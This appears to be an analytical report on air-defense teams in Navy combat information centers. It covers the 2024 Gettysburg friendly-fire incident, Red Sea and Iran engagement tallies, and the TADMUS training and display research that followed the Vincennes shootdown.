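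The Navy redacted the names of those it held responsible and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved" but that he felt no obligation to publish them. The secrecy had already caused trouble inside the strike group. Squadron mates of the downed aircrew had received a written account of the ejection, which a third party posted on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no one correcting the problem or being held accountable. Retired Commander Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS *Cole* when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that lawmakers and the public needed to see the root causes and who had been held accountable for them.

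### Trust in equipment, or expectation and coordination

The Associated Press reports that the investigators largely faulted the CIC sailors for poor training and for relying too much on technology. The Navy's summary in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) cites a lack of integrated training, forceful backup on the cruiser, and cohesion across the strike group, but does not mention the equipment.

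Misplaced trust explains part of the error. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The team took the absence of a friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft, when it largely reflected the state of the ship's equipment. This is the second kind of automation bias, in which people miss what a machine fails to show. On *Vincennes*, by contrast, the computers had the right data, but the crew relied on one another's reports instead.

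A CIC team cannot see aircraft at night from inside a ship and has to rely on its equipment for nearly everything. The sailors did not get the warning at the handover, so they relied on equipment that others aboard knew was faulty. Their mistake was as much a failure of communication as of judgment about machines, and calling it "relying too much on technology" makes them sound more careless than the evidence supports.

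The team's expectations led it to treat an unidentified track as a threat. The team thought the jets had landed, did not understand the plan for their return, and had spent hours under attack. If it had expected jets to return at that time, it would have had an obvious explanation for an unknown track heading for the carrier. Fatigue may also have contributed. The investigators mention "physiological and psychological factors" that may have made it harder for the sailors to understand the situation, but the published accounts do not show how much these mattered.

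Faulty equipment and mistaken expectations best explain why *Gettysburg* misidentified the jets, and poor coordination best explains why no one corrected the mistake. Equipment faults cannot explain what happened on the carrier, where at least one display showed the aircraft as friendly. Working IFF would probably have prevented the shooting by itself. Even with the IFF broken, a short radio exchange with the carrier about which aircraft were still in the air might have prevented it.

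### Software fixes and retraining

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, which had exposed a number of software problems. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem on *Gettysburg* "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, so other crews had been making decisions with the same weakness in their equipment. The officer said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software faults.

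Eyer's account suggests that the Navy also needs to tell crews about known software faults. He says the Navy routinely delivers software with known faults, decides which ones can wait for the next version, and does not tell the ship's crew what they are. He considers this acceptable for trivial faults, but not for ones that affect identification. New software will have faults too, and a crew can compensate only for those it knows about. It is unclear from the announced changes whether ships now receive a list of known faults.

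The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its center for surface and mine warfare tactics. It set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to ensure lessons from mishaps reach later training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands. Officials have not published results showing whether watchstanders now speak up sooner or pass on equipment faults more reliably.

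Training courses and software updates cannot fix some of the causes. *Gettysburg* missed most of its training with the carrier because the Navy was short of refueling ships, and the cruiser spent much of the deployment away from the carrier. When the investigations came out, the Navy still had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea.

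## The combat record in the Red Sea and against Iran

Since October 2023, Aegis crews have shot down large numbers of drones and missiles, first in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, and then in the 2026 war with Iran. These fights provide evidence about CIC teams that did their job, whereas accident investigations describe teams that failed. Most of the combat evidence comes from the Navy itself or from officers speaking to reporters.

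### Counting the engagements

In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, commander of the Navy's surface forces, gave the fullest figures for the Red Sea. He said in *Status of the Force Address as delivered* (McLane, 2025) that 26 ships had operated within range of Houthi weapons. The same day, he told a conference panel that ships had fired 220 missiles and 160 five-inch shells in 15 months. Ziezulewicz (2025) reported in *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* that Navy ships, aircraft and submarines together had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles.

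*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports 380 separate engagements. That is the sum of 220 missiles and 160 shells, so it probably counts rounds fired. McLane estimated that ships used about two rounds per incoming missile, which would make the number of targets much smaller.

Navy statements and press reports give counts for particular ships and dates. They include the U.S. Navy's account of the destroyer *Carney*'s first battle, *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024), The Christian Science Monitor's *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle*, which reporters wrote after visiting the destroyer *Laboon*, and Bahtic's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026).

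| Ships | Date | Weapons shot down | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carney* | October 19, 2023 | 15 drones, 4 land-attack cruise missiles | U.S. Navy |
| *Laboon*, other ships and carrier jets | January 9, 2024 | 18 drones, 2 anti-ship cruise missiles, 1 ballistic missile | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Five destroyers | To February 1, 2024 | More than 50 drones, about 20 missiles | *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* |
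| *Spruance* | November 11, 2024 | 7 drones, 3 anti-ship cruise missiles, 3 anti-ship ballistic missiles | McLane |
| *Spruance* | 2025–26 deployment | 12 drones, 4 anti-ship cruise missiles | Bahtic |

Official counts do not always agree. The Navy first credited *Carney* with 51 engagements, but McLane later gave 55, with 71 missiles fired over a 235-day deployment. For *Spruance*, *Ready* (Alfaro, 2026) lists seven drones and six missiles for its whole time in the region in 2024, the same numbers McLane gave for one attack. Yet Holzer and Cichon list an earlier attack on the ship, on September 27, and *Surface Sailors Level-up, Control the Air* (Sanders, 2025) credits one of its air intercept controllers with six drone kills. The ship's total may leave out drones that fighters shot down under its direction.

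The figures for the war with Iran are less complete. The destroyer *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* was the air and missile defense commander for the *Abraham Lincoln* strike group, according to Seapower Magazine's *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returns to Hawaii from 10-month deployment* (2026). *Gettysburg* had the same role in 2024. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) reports that *Petersen* warded off "scores" of Iranian missiles and drones. The Navy's release does not give a number, and "warded off" could include weapons that other ships or jets destroyed.

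Another destroyer in the group, *Michael Murphy*, coordinated the defense of 14 American and coalition vessels and made 12 transits of the Strait of Hormuz under threat of attack, according to Seapower Magazine's *USS Michael Murphy Returns to Pearl Harbor Following an 11-Month Combat Deployment* (2026). In September 2026 Iran said it had struck two American destroyers, but U.S. Central Command denied it, according to Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026).

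### Nine to twenty seconds

*Carney*'s first battle began at about 4 p.m. on October 19, 2023, and lasted ten hours. A radar technician in the sleeping quarters heard an order to "clear the weatherdecks" and did not know what it meant. Then he heard missiles leaving the ship. The crew had trained for such an attack but had never faced one.

Later in the deployment, *Carney* also faced anti-ship ballistic missiles, which no navy had encountered in combat before. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters in May 2024 that the team had to decide whether a missile was coming toward the ship and whether *Carney*'s weapons could reach it, then make sure no sailor was out on deck. The whole sequence took nine to 20 seconds, according to Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*.

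Robertson said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers and watch teams. This suggests that they often had to act without waiting for him, since he could not stay in the CIC for eight months. He was in the CIC on October 19, according to the caption of a Navy photograph in Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. The published accounts do not identify who ordered each shot.

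It is also unclear whether *Carney* used Auto-Special. Robertson declined to discuss which weapons the ship had fired, and the Navy classifies engagement settings. Nine seconds is enough time for one short exchange and a button press, or for watching an automatic rule run. People had to clear the deck in either case, so Robertson's description does not show which happened.

The team sometimes had to talk to other ships as well. *Laboon*'s crew might have only seconds to confirm a launch, confer with nearby ships and open fire.

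Petty Officer Chance Clark, the identification supervisor on *Spruance* during one of its 2024 engagements, told Alfaro that he "just did what I had been taught, like muscle memory." Such drilling saves time when the target is clearly a missile. Clark's account does not describe a contact that was hard to identify, and the Navy published it to promote a training program.

### Drones that look like aircraft

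Doubtful contacts were the harder part of the job, as several current and retired surface warfare officers told Ziezulewicz for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (2025). One said a missile from Yemen was easy to recognize by its origin and speed, but drones "just act like airplanes."

A former destroyer captain described a routine called "hook and look," in which the tactical action officer selects an unknown track and tries to identify it. If the track was flying toward the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, the officer would first assume it was an American F/A-18, then look for confirmation. *Gettysburg*'s team instead assumed that jets approaching their carrier were hostile.

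A drone may appear in the same direction and at the same range as a friendly jet, but at a lower altitude. Operators or the radar system can then swap the two tracks, so the captain wanted people to check and interrogate them again. If one operator needs 15 seconds for each of 15 aircraft, a full round takes almost four minutes, during which a jet at 340 knots flies 39 km.

Clutter can cause the opposite error, in which a crew dismisses a real missile as a false track. Dust and heat in the Red Sea can produce false tracks that seem to approach at 780 knots and then vanish. The former captain warned that a crew that routinely deletes such tracks "could end up dropping a missile." The settings that reduce this clutter depend on the ship's exact location and the weather, so the crew has to keep adjusting them.

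Other ships do not always provide an independent check on a track's identity. According to the same officer, someone in the strike group can force an identity onto a track over Link 16, and that identity will replace the label on other ships even if their crews disagree. Correct and incorrect identifications can therefore both spread quickly.

### The missile that reached *Gravely*

On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, describes this as the gun's first use in the conflict. Destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At 300 m/s, a missile takes about 43 seconds to travel eight miles and about five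 seconds to travel one.

A defense official confirmed the incident to Military Times (2024) but would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that it might have flown too low for the radar to detect it early, or that *Gravely* might have fired another weapon and missed. An operator could also have been slow to recognize the threat. No published evidence favors one of these explanations. It is also unclear from reports whether a sailor fired the Phalanx or it fired automatically, and whether the missile was aimed at *Gravely*.

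If the team made a mistake, another layer of weapons compensated for it. These layers protect a ship against a missile that the ship's crew has missed, but not a friendly aircraft that the crew has misidentified.

### Months on alert

*Laboon* and similar destroyers spent six days out of seven within range of Houthi weapons. Captain Wroe, who oversaw the destroyers, said in June 2024 that the threat was there on "every single watch" and that some ships had been out for more than seven months. The destroyer *Mason* spent 215 days in the danger zone.

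Firing decisions took up very little of that time. If each of *Carney*'s 55 engagements had taken 20 seconds, they would have added up to about 18 minutes in 235 days. Drones are slower and allow more time, but the team still spent most of a watch looking at ordinary traffic and clutter.

Crews grew calmer with experience. Robertson said his crew felt most anxious after the first engagement, before they had learned the pattern of the attacks. In USNI News' *Crew of USS Mason Adapted to Demands of Intense Red Sea Deployment*, a petty officer recalled that new launches eventually became part of the daily routine. Familiarity probably made crews faster, but it could also make them less careful, as the former destroyer captain's warning about clutter shows.

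During *Spruance*'s battle in November 2024, the crew brought food to people at their stations. McLane said that sailors did not want to hand over the watch, and that those who did came back to check on the next section. He told this as a story about morale. Staying at the console avoids a risky handover, but it also leaves tired people making decisions. Off-watch sailors also lost rest on the destroyer *O'Kane*, where they spent the early hours of one morning carrying shells to reload the gun.

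These accounts do not give the number of watch sections, the hours of sleep or the rate of errors late in a deployment. The Navy measured working hours and sleep after the 2017 collisions, but there are no comparable published figures for crews in combat.

Deployments became much longer in 2026. Ellis-Jones (2026), in *Destroyer That Has Been Deployed Longer Than Any Since WWII Returns Home*, reports that *Petersen* was away for 300 days, *Michael Murphy* for 346 and *Spruance* for 357. The Navy had long treated seven months as standard, but its top admiral told sailors to expect at least ten. Nieberg (2026), in *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. comes home after 10 months at sea*, mentions concerns about mental health among sailors on the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, but these are only indirect evidence about the destroyers' CIC teams.

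### Friendly fire as a share of the fighting

*Gettysburg* fired at two American jets during the 15 months that McLane's totals cover. Two jets equal about 0.5 percent of the more than 400 Houthi targets, but the rate for ships alone would be higher because aircraft engaged some of those targets. If the 220 missiles include the two that *Gettysburg* fired at the jets, 0.9 percent were fired at friendly aircraft.

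Neither figure is the chance that a crew will shoot at a friendly aircraft it is tracking. Calculating that chance would require the number of friendly flights that crews tracked and correctly left alone, which is not public. That number must be far larger than 400, so the error rate per flight would be far lower. One incident is also too few for a firm estimate. Under the usual statistics for rare events, it is consistent with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6 incidents in the same amount of fighting. The counts for 2026 are too scattered for even this rough comparison.

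A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all 55 of *Carney*'s engagements had been against weapons aimed at the ship, and any failure would have meant a hit, a crew that failed 1 percent of the time would still have had a 58 percent chance of avoiding every hit. Fifty-five successes rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 5 percent.

The opposition was also limited for much of the campaign. Van Tol said in early 2024 that the Houthis' weapons did not seem very advanced. Military Times reported that Central Command's statements up to then showed destroyers mostly shooting down one or two targets at a time. *Spruance*'s fight that November was a harder test, but crews in a war with a stronger navy would face larger attacks and more jamming.

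Near misses involving friendly aircraft are even less likely to become public than *Gravely*'s close call. If an operator mislabels a jet and a colleague corrects the label ten seconds later, the team has worked as intended, but outsiders have no reason to hear about it. The public record therefore omits many of the cases needed to show how often one person catches another's mistake.

### Sending the battle ashore

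The Navy can find some of those cases because Aegis ships record their engagements. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics for surface ships, leads the analysis. Eckstein (2024) describes most of the process in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*.

1. After an engagement, the crew prepares a "storyboard" of what happened from its point of view. The ship sends this ashore with data from its radars, other sensors and combat system.
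2. Specialists from the center, Navy laboratories, Johns Hopkins University and Lockheed Martin reconstruct the engagement.
3. The center sends the ship urgent advice about enemy behavior, tactics and equipment settings.
4. Navy engineers and Lockheed Martin look for possible software fixes. They can send small changes to ships without waiting for the next major version of Aegis.
5. Instructors add the new threats and tactics to exercises for the next ships to deploy.

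Ships once had to return to port so that someone could remove the data tapes and mail them to the Navy's laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia. They now send the data by radio. McLane said that analyzing the first Red Sea engagement took about 40 days, but that by January 2025 an analysis took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. In August 2024, a Navy training commander told USNI News (2024) that the time had fallen from 55 days to 72 hours. The two officers may have been timing different parts of the process.

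*Mason* sent about five terabytes of data during its deployment. Its crew also replayed their engagements in the CIC for sailors from *John S. McCain* and showed them how they had set up the system. Classroom simulators now reproduce the Red Sea's clutter and the flight paths of Houthi drones. An analyst told Defense News (2024) that by October 2024 ships were relying more on guns, electronic warfare and cheaper interceptors.

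The recordings also show mistakes a crew may not have noticed. McLane said the analysts sometimes found a software problem, which specialists flew out to correct, and sometimes found that sailors needed a reminder of which buttons to press. He explained that people misremember what happened in a fight, as the *Vincennes* crew did in 1988.

This gives CIC teams a check that does not depend on anyone speaking up during the fight, but it works only afterward, and its lessons help only if they reach the people on watch. When *Gettysburg* fired on the jets, the Navy had been analyzing Red Sea engagements for 14 months, yet the cruiser's new watch did not know that the ship's IFF was failing.

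## Team-training experiments after Vincennes

On *Vincennes*, several people in the CIC had evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14, but the team never combined it. That failure and the attack on *Stark* led the Navy to start TADMUS, a research program on decision-making under stress that ran through most of the 1990s. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) explains that earlier programs had tried to give officers more time by processing and displaying information faster. TADMUS researchers also studied how people used that time, and whether training or better displays could prevent their mistakes.

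The Office of Naval Technology sponsored the program until the Office of Naval Research took over. A Navy laboratory in San Diego led the work on displays and decision aids, and another in Orlando led the work on training. ALPHATECH, a contractor, designed several of the experiments.

### A CIC made of personal computers

The researchers needed a simulator quickly, so they adapted one that the Navy had developed in 1984 to train antisubmarine teams. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes the result, known as DEFTT. Six networked personal computers served as the consoles of the captain, tactical action officer, air-defense coordinator, tactical information coordinator, identification supervisor and electronic warfare supervisor. Some experiments left out the captain and used a team of five.

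Team members could listen to two circuits at once, and the experimenters could add background noise. A control station updated the positions of up to 150 ships and aircraft every six seconds and recorded what each operator did.

Most scenarios took place in the Persian Gulf and lasted about half an hour. The designers made them harder by adding contacts or by making the contacts' intentions less clear. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports that a typical scenario ended with the suspicious aircraft flying away, as often happens at sea. This left no correct outcome against which to score a decision to fire, so the researchers scored the steps leading up to the decision, such as whether the team sent warnings and used all its sources of information. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a trained team would shoot down an airliner.

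In trials with ten teams, observers counted 148 errors. The most common was losing the tactical picture, with 33 cases, 18 of them in a single scenario. The next most common, with 21 cases, was failing to act on information that a team member had already obtained and reported. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one, much like the mix-up that Captain Rogers later blamed for the false report of a descent.

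### Coordination and adaptation training

ALPHATECH trained teams to change how they worked as their workload increased. Trainees learned to recognize signs of stress, watch for overloaded colleagues and help them, and send information before anyone requested it. An identification supervisor, for example, would report a missing IFF reply without waiting for the air-defense coordinator to ask. Trainees watched scripted videos of good and bad teamwork, practiced in two scenarios, and finished with a video in which a retired rear admiral spoke about teamwork.

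*Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) describes the experiment that tested this training. Fifty-nine officers and one civilian took part, in 12 five-person teams. Half were students at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island, and half were at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Each team completed a busy scenario and a quieter one, received its assigned training, and then completed two more scenarios.

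Four teams received the coordination training. Another four received the same training, and the experimenters also prompted their tactical action officers to give the team an assessment of the situation every three minutes. The remaining four, the control group, received no significant training. Two naval officers at each site rated air-defense performance and teamwork on scales from 1 to 7. Green reports these average scores.

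| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Coordination training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| Coordination training and updates | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

The control teams hardly improved, while both trained groups gained between 0.7 and 0.9 of a point. Green found that training had a statistically significant effect on performance (p = 0.011) and on teamwork (p = 0.008). By his figures, coordination training alone raised performance about 0.65 standard deviations more than no training, a moderate effect.

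The evidence for this result is weaker than the p-values indicate. Green treated 24 scenario runs as independent, but they came from 12 teams that each completed two runs. Much of the coordination-training group's average gain also came from very large improvements in two of its eight runs.

The busy scenarios did not significantly lower the scores in Green's analysis. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the training improved teamwork in a simulator, but not that it protected teams from stress, its main purpose. Green doubted that any laboratory could reproduce the stress of real operations, where one unknown aircraft may worry a crew as much as a dozen contacts. Sperry, however, who compared only the four best teams with the three worst, found that their average rating for coordinated behavior fell from 5.03 in the quieter scenarios to 4.13 in the busy ones.

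### Measuring anticipation

The researchers wanted to know whether team members foresaw what others would need. They used the anticipation ratio,

A = T / R

where T is the number of messages that teammates send a person unasked, and R is the number of requests that person makes. If a tactical action officer receives 3.3 unrequested messages a minute and makes 2.1 requests, the ratio is 1.57.

According to Butchibabu (2016), a ratio above one means that team members "push" more information than others have to "pull" from them. Butchibabu describes the ratio as total communications divided by requests, but a ratio defined that way could never fall below one, because requests are communications too. Sperry's definition fits this interpretation better. To collect the data, two psychologists sorted everything the teams said by direction, type and content. After about 16 hours of practice, the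 psychologists agreed 85 percent of the time.

Butchibabu cites research by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who worked on the ALPHATECH experiments, as evidence that teams under time pressure work faster when members volunteer information. Teams that do this also tend to make fewer errors when workloads are heavy.

But the ratio counts messages whether or not they are true or useful. The tactical information coordinator on *Vincennes* kept reminding the commanders about the approaching aircraft, and every unrequested report of a descent would have raised the team's score. A CIC team therefore needs a second measure, such as how often someone checks an important report before acting on it.

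Sperry found that tactical action officers on the best teams spoke 3.2 times a minute, compared with 2.0 on the worst, partly because they reported more often to people outside the ship. Their subordinates' speaking rates did not differ significantly between the best and worst teams.

Sperry also found that the best teams had much higher teamwork ratings, but this is weak evidence that teamwork caused their success. The same observers rated both teamwork and performance, so a good impression of a team could have raised both scores. The observers in California were also more lenient than those in Rhode Island, and Sperry ranked teams from both sites together.

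### When the leader announces an assessment

The teams that heard an update every three minutes finished with the highest scores, but they had started more than a point ahead of the others. They improved by only 0.12 of a point more than the teams with coordination training alone, and Green did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

In one of two earlier ALPHATECH experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School, Sperry reports, telling team members the leader's current assessment reduced explicit coordination but increased errors. In the other, performance fell when the experimenters increased stress, risk and feedback to subordinates. The later experiment may have avoided some of this harm by teaching people how to use the updates. It also relied on observers' ratings, which may not have captured the same errors.

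After an update, team members were supposed to report only what differed from the leader's assessment. This saves time but, much like command by negation, makes silence look like agreement. Once the tactical action officer has called a track an F-14, an operator who thinks it may be an airliner must openly contradict a superior to say so. Green therefore recommended training subordinates to speak up when they disagreed, since they might have critical information the leader lacked. Without such training, regular updates could spread a mistake through the team faster than anyone corrected it.

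### Cross-training

In cross-training, team members learn each other's jobs by hearing them explained, watching them done, or doing them for a while. The aim is to learn what each teammate needs and when, not necessarily to be able to replace them. For instance, an electronic warfare supervisor who has sat at the air-defense coordinator's console knows how little the person making the recommendation can learn from a one-word report.

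Johnston and colleagues write that team communication improves when members know what information the others need. But the early experiments used pairs of students flying a simulated fighter and small teams of Navy recruits working at simplified radar displays. Both tasks were much simpler than air defense on an Aegis ship, and none of the teams had worked together for months, as a ship's crew would have.

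*Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared cross-training with two alternatives, using 26 teams that flew simulated missions with an uncrewed aircraft. Cross-trained teams learned one another's roles, a second group learned a fixed procedure, and a third received "perturbation training," in which the experimenters disrupted the team's usual ways of coordinating during practice. The third group did best in two of the three missions that tested how well teams adapted to something new. Cross-trained teams did best in the other mission and gained the most shared knowledge, while teams that had learned a fixed procedure adapted least well.

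This suggests that CIC teams should practice with broken equipment as well as learn one another's jobs. An operator who knows what the coordinator needs may still fail to deliver it if a message gets stuck in the computer and the team has never practiced another way of sending it.

### Briefing and self-correction

Team dimensional training teaches a crew to review its own teamwork after an exercise. It groups behavior into four areas: exchanging information, communicating clearly, supporting one another, and showing initiative or leadership. Johnston and colleagues prepared a version for student officers.

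1. Trainees watched a ten-minute video on the four areas, then spent 20 minutes identifying examples of them in CIC work.
2. They completed a scenario while observers wrote down good and bad examples of teamwork.
3. An instructor replayed the scenario, pausing at difficult moments, and showed the team what had really been happening.
4. The team discussed its own behavior in each of the four areas and decided what to improve.
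5. Before a second scenario, the trainee acting as captain briefed the team on those goals. Afterward, the same trainee led the discussion, with little help from the instructor.

The replay in the third step gives people an account of events that doesn't depend on memory. In the fourth step, they must recall specific cases in which a colleague needed help or a report went unanswered. A junior operator can also say that nobody acted on a warning, which is easier in a classroom than during an engagement.

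Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2008) tested this approach in *Guided team self-correction*, with 25 Navy command and control teams in one study and 13 in another. The comparison teams had their usual kind of debriefing, which went through events in order and involved them less in the discussion. In the first study, teams that corrected themselves developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In the second, such teams also worked together better and achieved better results.

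This is some of the most relevant evidence from the research because it comes from Navy teams and compares the training with ordinary practice. But the second study is small, and it does not separate the effect of the four categories from the effect of letting the team do more of the talking.

### Critical thinking about ambiguous contacts

Critical-thinking training teaches officers to test their explanation of a contact's behavior. They first build a story that accounts for the evidence, for example that an enemy fighter is coming to join a gun battle. They then look for gaps and contradictions in the story, consider other explanations, and decide whether they have time to continue. They also prepare for being wrong.

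In one exercise, trainees imagine that a crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false, and they explain how that could be. An officer who thinks a silent aircraft is a fighter must think of other reasons for its silence. For example, its pilots may be busy talking to air traffic controllers, as those of Flight 655 were.

Johnston and colleagues drew on this work for a two-and-a-half-hour computer course. In its seven modules, students made decisions about short CIC scenes with heavy workloads and incomplete information, and took tests along the way. Of the program's methods, this course most directly teaches people to question an identification that everyone else has accepted.

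*Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, lists critical-thinking training among the methods that improved performance in experiments but does not give the size of the improvement. Critical thinking takes time, so it suits a slow contact whose intent is unclear much better than a missile seconds from impact. A team also needs to know when to stop considering alternatives, because an officer who keeps looking for innocent explanations may never defend the ship.

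### Stress-exposure training

In stress-exposure training, trainees first learn how stress affects the body, attention and teamwork. They then learn ways to keep working under stress and practice them as conditions gradually become harder.

McCarthy and colleagues describe a lesson about a combat systems coordinator whose ship loses its data link. In the first version, the coordinator shouts at the other operators, gets angry and stops giving directions. In the second, the coordinator relaxes tense neck muscles, thinks "I can handle this," and asks the team what happened. The link's radio frequency had changed, and the coordinator restores the connection. The team later discusses why no one had switched frequencies on time.

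Students next describe situations of their own in which such techniques could help. In a computer exercise, they choose world events and teammates' behavior to set the level of stress, then try different responses. A student who fails the final test may have to repeat lessons.

McCarthy and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Saunders and colleagues of 37 studies of stress inoculation training, the clinical method from which this training developed. The meta-analysis found that the method reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. However, most of those studies did not involve CIC teams. Staying calm also does not correct a false report, and the senior air-defense officer on *Vincennes* might have been calm and still trusted the people who told him that the aircraft was descending.

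### The final experiment

Teaching all of the program's methods would have taken about twelve and a half hours. For a final experiment, Johnston and colleagues cut this to five and a half hours by concentrating on decision-making and teamwork and leaving out most of the stress training. They combined the shorter course with a new display for the captain and tactical action officer.

Researchers planned to compare eight six-person teams that had the training and the display with eight that had neither. All participants were students at the Surface Warfare Officers School with at least 48 hours of experience on the simulator. Each team would complete four 30-minute scenarios. The researchers would measure how quickly and accurately the team carried out the steps from detection to engagement, how well it worked together, which threats its leaders considered most important, and how heavy the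 workload felt.

When Johnston and colleagues described the experiment in June 1999, four teams in each group had finished, and the rest were due to take part that June and September. Five other teams had tested the display without the training in 1998. The paper contains no results, so it is evidence only of what the researchers expected from combining the display with the training.

The design would have limited the conclusions in any case. If the teams with both training and the display had done better, the main comparison could not have shown which was responsible. Eight teams per group were also too few to detect anything but a large effect. A standard test would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as that of coordination training in the earlier experiment.

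### Students as crews, officers as judges

The student teams had a full day to practice only air defense, which a ship's crew may not have. Unlike most crews, they had not served together. Of the 60 people in the coordination experiment, 17 had never been to sea, although every tactical action officer had done the job before. A ship's crew might gain less from the training because its members have already learned to anticipate one another, or more because they have bad habits to correct.

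The same research teams designed the training, the scenarios and the rating forms. If trainees learn that good teams offer help and observers give points for offering help, the teamwork score will rise even if the team's decisions are no better. The performance score is a somewhat better test because it included judging a contact's intentions and following the rules of engagement. The experimenters also tested people soon after training, but a crew needs the skill months later, in the middle of a night watch.

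In the coordination experiment, the observers' ratings had a respectable overall reliability of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but scoring patterns still differed noticeably between the two sites. Green could not explain the difference and recommended a review of how the contractor had chosen and trained the observers. He also noted the standard advice to use the same observers throughout and not tell them which teams had received which training.

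Johnston and colleagues called getting raters to agree adequately on the main performance measure "a major challenge." They had the raters discuss each stage of an engagement until they reached a consensus, write more precise criteria and keep a reference notebook. They also scored planning and action separately, because teams often announced what they intended to do but delayed reporting that they had done it. Otherwise, an observer who heard only the plan might have credited a team with an action it never took.

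### From the laboratory to the fleet

Team dimensional training has the clearest path into the fleet. Researchers developed it further in a separate program to support shipboard instructors. But when Smith-Jentsch and colleagues tested it, the teams they studied still usually debriefed the older way, so the method had not become routine everywhere.

McCarthy and colleagues planned to combine the lessons on stress, teamwork and decision-making in one computer course. The Navy had less money and smaller crews and was spending more time overseas, so it wanted training that sailors could do aboard ship with fewer instructors. The researchers expected to test the course at a Navy school over the following year. They thought instructors would still be most useful for leading team exercises and helping people discuss their mistakes, which a computer could not do as well.

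It is harder to tell how much of the program survives in current training. The 2021 course for Aegis tactical action officers uses a simulated CIC and experienced mentors, but the Navy's description does not mention TADMUS. In 2024 *Gettysburg*'s watchstanders did not provide forceful backup, which resembles the supporting behavior taught in team dimensional training. But the ship had missed most of its planned training with the carrier, so the case is better evidence of whether crews get to practice together than of whether these methods work.

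A 2007 meta-analysis by Salas, Nichols and Driskell found that team training produced a small to moderate improvement on average. It found that coordination and adaptation training contributed the most and that cross-training had little benefit.

A 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, listed in Grote (2023), bears on the reason for training teams this way. It found that team performance had a correlation of 0.32 with how far members shared the same understanding, and 0.44 with how well they knew who in the team knew what. These figures come from many kinds of teams and do not measure the effect of training. Still, they suggest that a tactical action officer may benefit more from knowing which operator has independent evidence about a track than from ensuring that everyone in the room sees it the same way.

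## Experiments with displays, decision aids and smaller teams

While the TADMUS researchers in Orlando worked on training, their colleagues in San Diego built a decision support system, a computer display for the captain and tactical action officer, who had to make sense of everyone else's reports. Later Navy researchers automated part of the operators' work and cut the air-defense team almost in half.

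### A display for two officers

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe the system's design, which started from an analysis of how officers in the Aegis CIC think. In 87 percent of the exchanges in which officers worked out what was happening, they matched events to something they had seen before. In 12 percent, they built a new explanation to fit the facts. Matching is fast, but it can fail when an airliner's track resembles a fighter's.

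The designers wanted to present the ship's existing data in a more useful form and leave the decisions to the officers. In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski expected the display to show only potentially important contacts, but by 1996 the designers had decided against filtering. The system still ranked the tracks and calculated a threat assessment for each.

| Part of the display | What it shows | Error it is meant to prevent |
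|---|---|---|
| Track profile | A side view of the aircraft's height and distance over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Forgetting what the aircraft has done |
| Track summary | Current data, IFF replies, radar signals and an arrow for rising or falling altitude | Confusing a climb with a descent |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current threat assessment, missing information, and assumptions | Holding on to a first impression |
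| Response manager | A timeline of planned actions, marking those already taken | Skipping or repeating a step |
| Priority list | The most urgent tracks, in order | Fixing on one track |

Each time an officer selects an aircraft, the track profile replays that aircraft's history. For Flight 655, it would have drawn a line rising steadily toward *Vincennes*. The altitude arrow gives the information Admiral Crowe wanted on the large screens in 1988.

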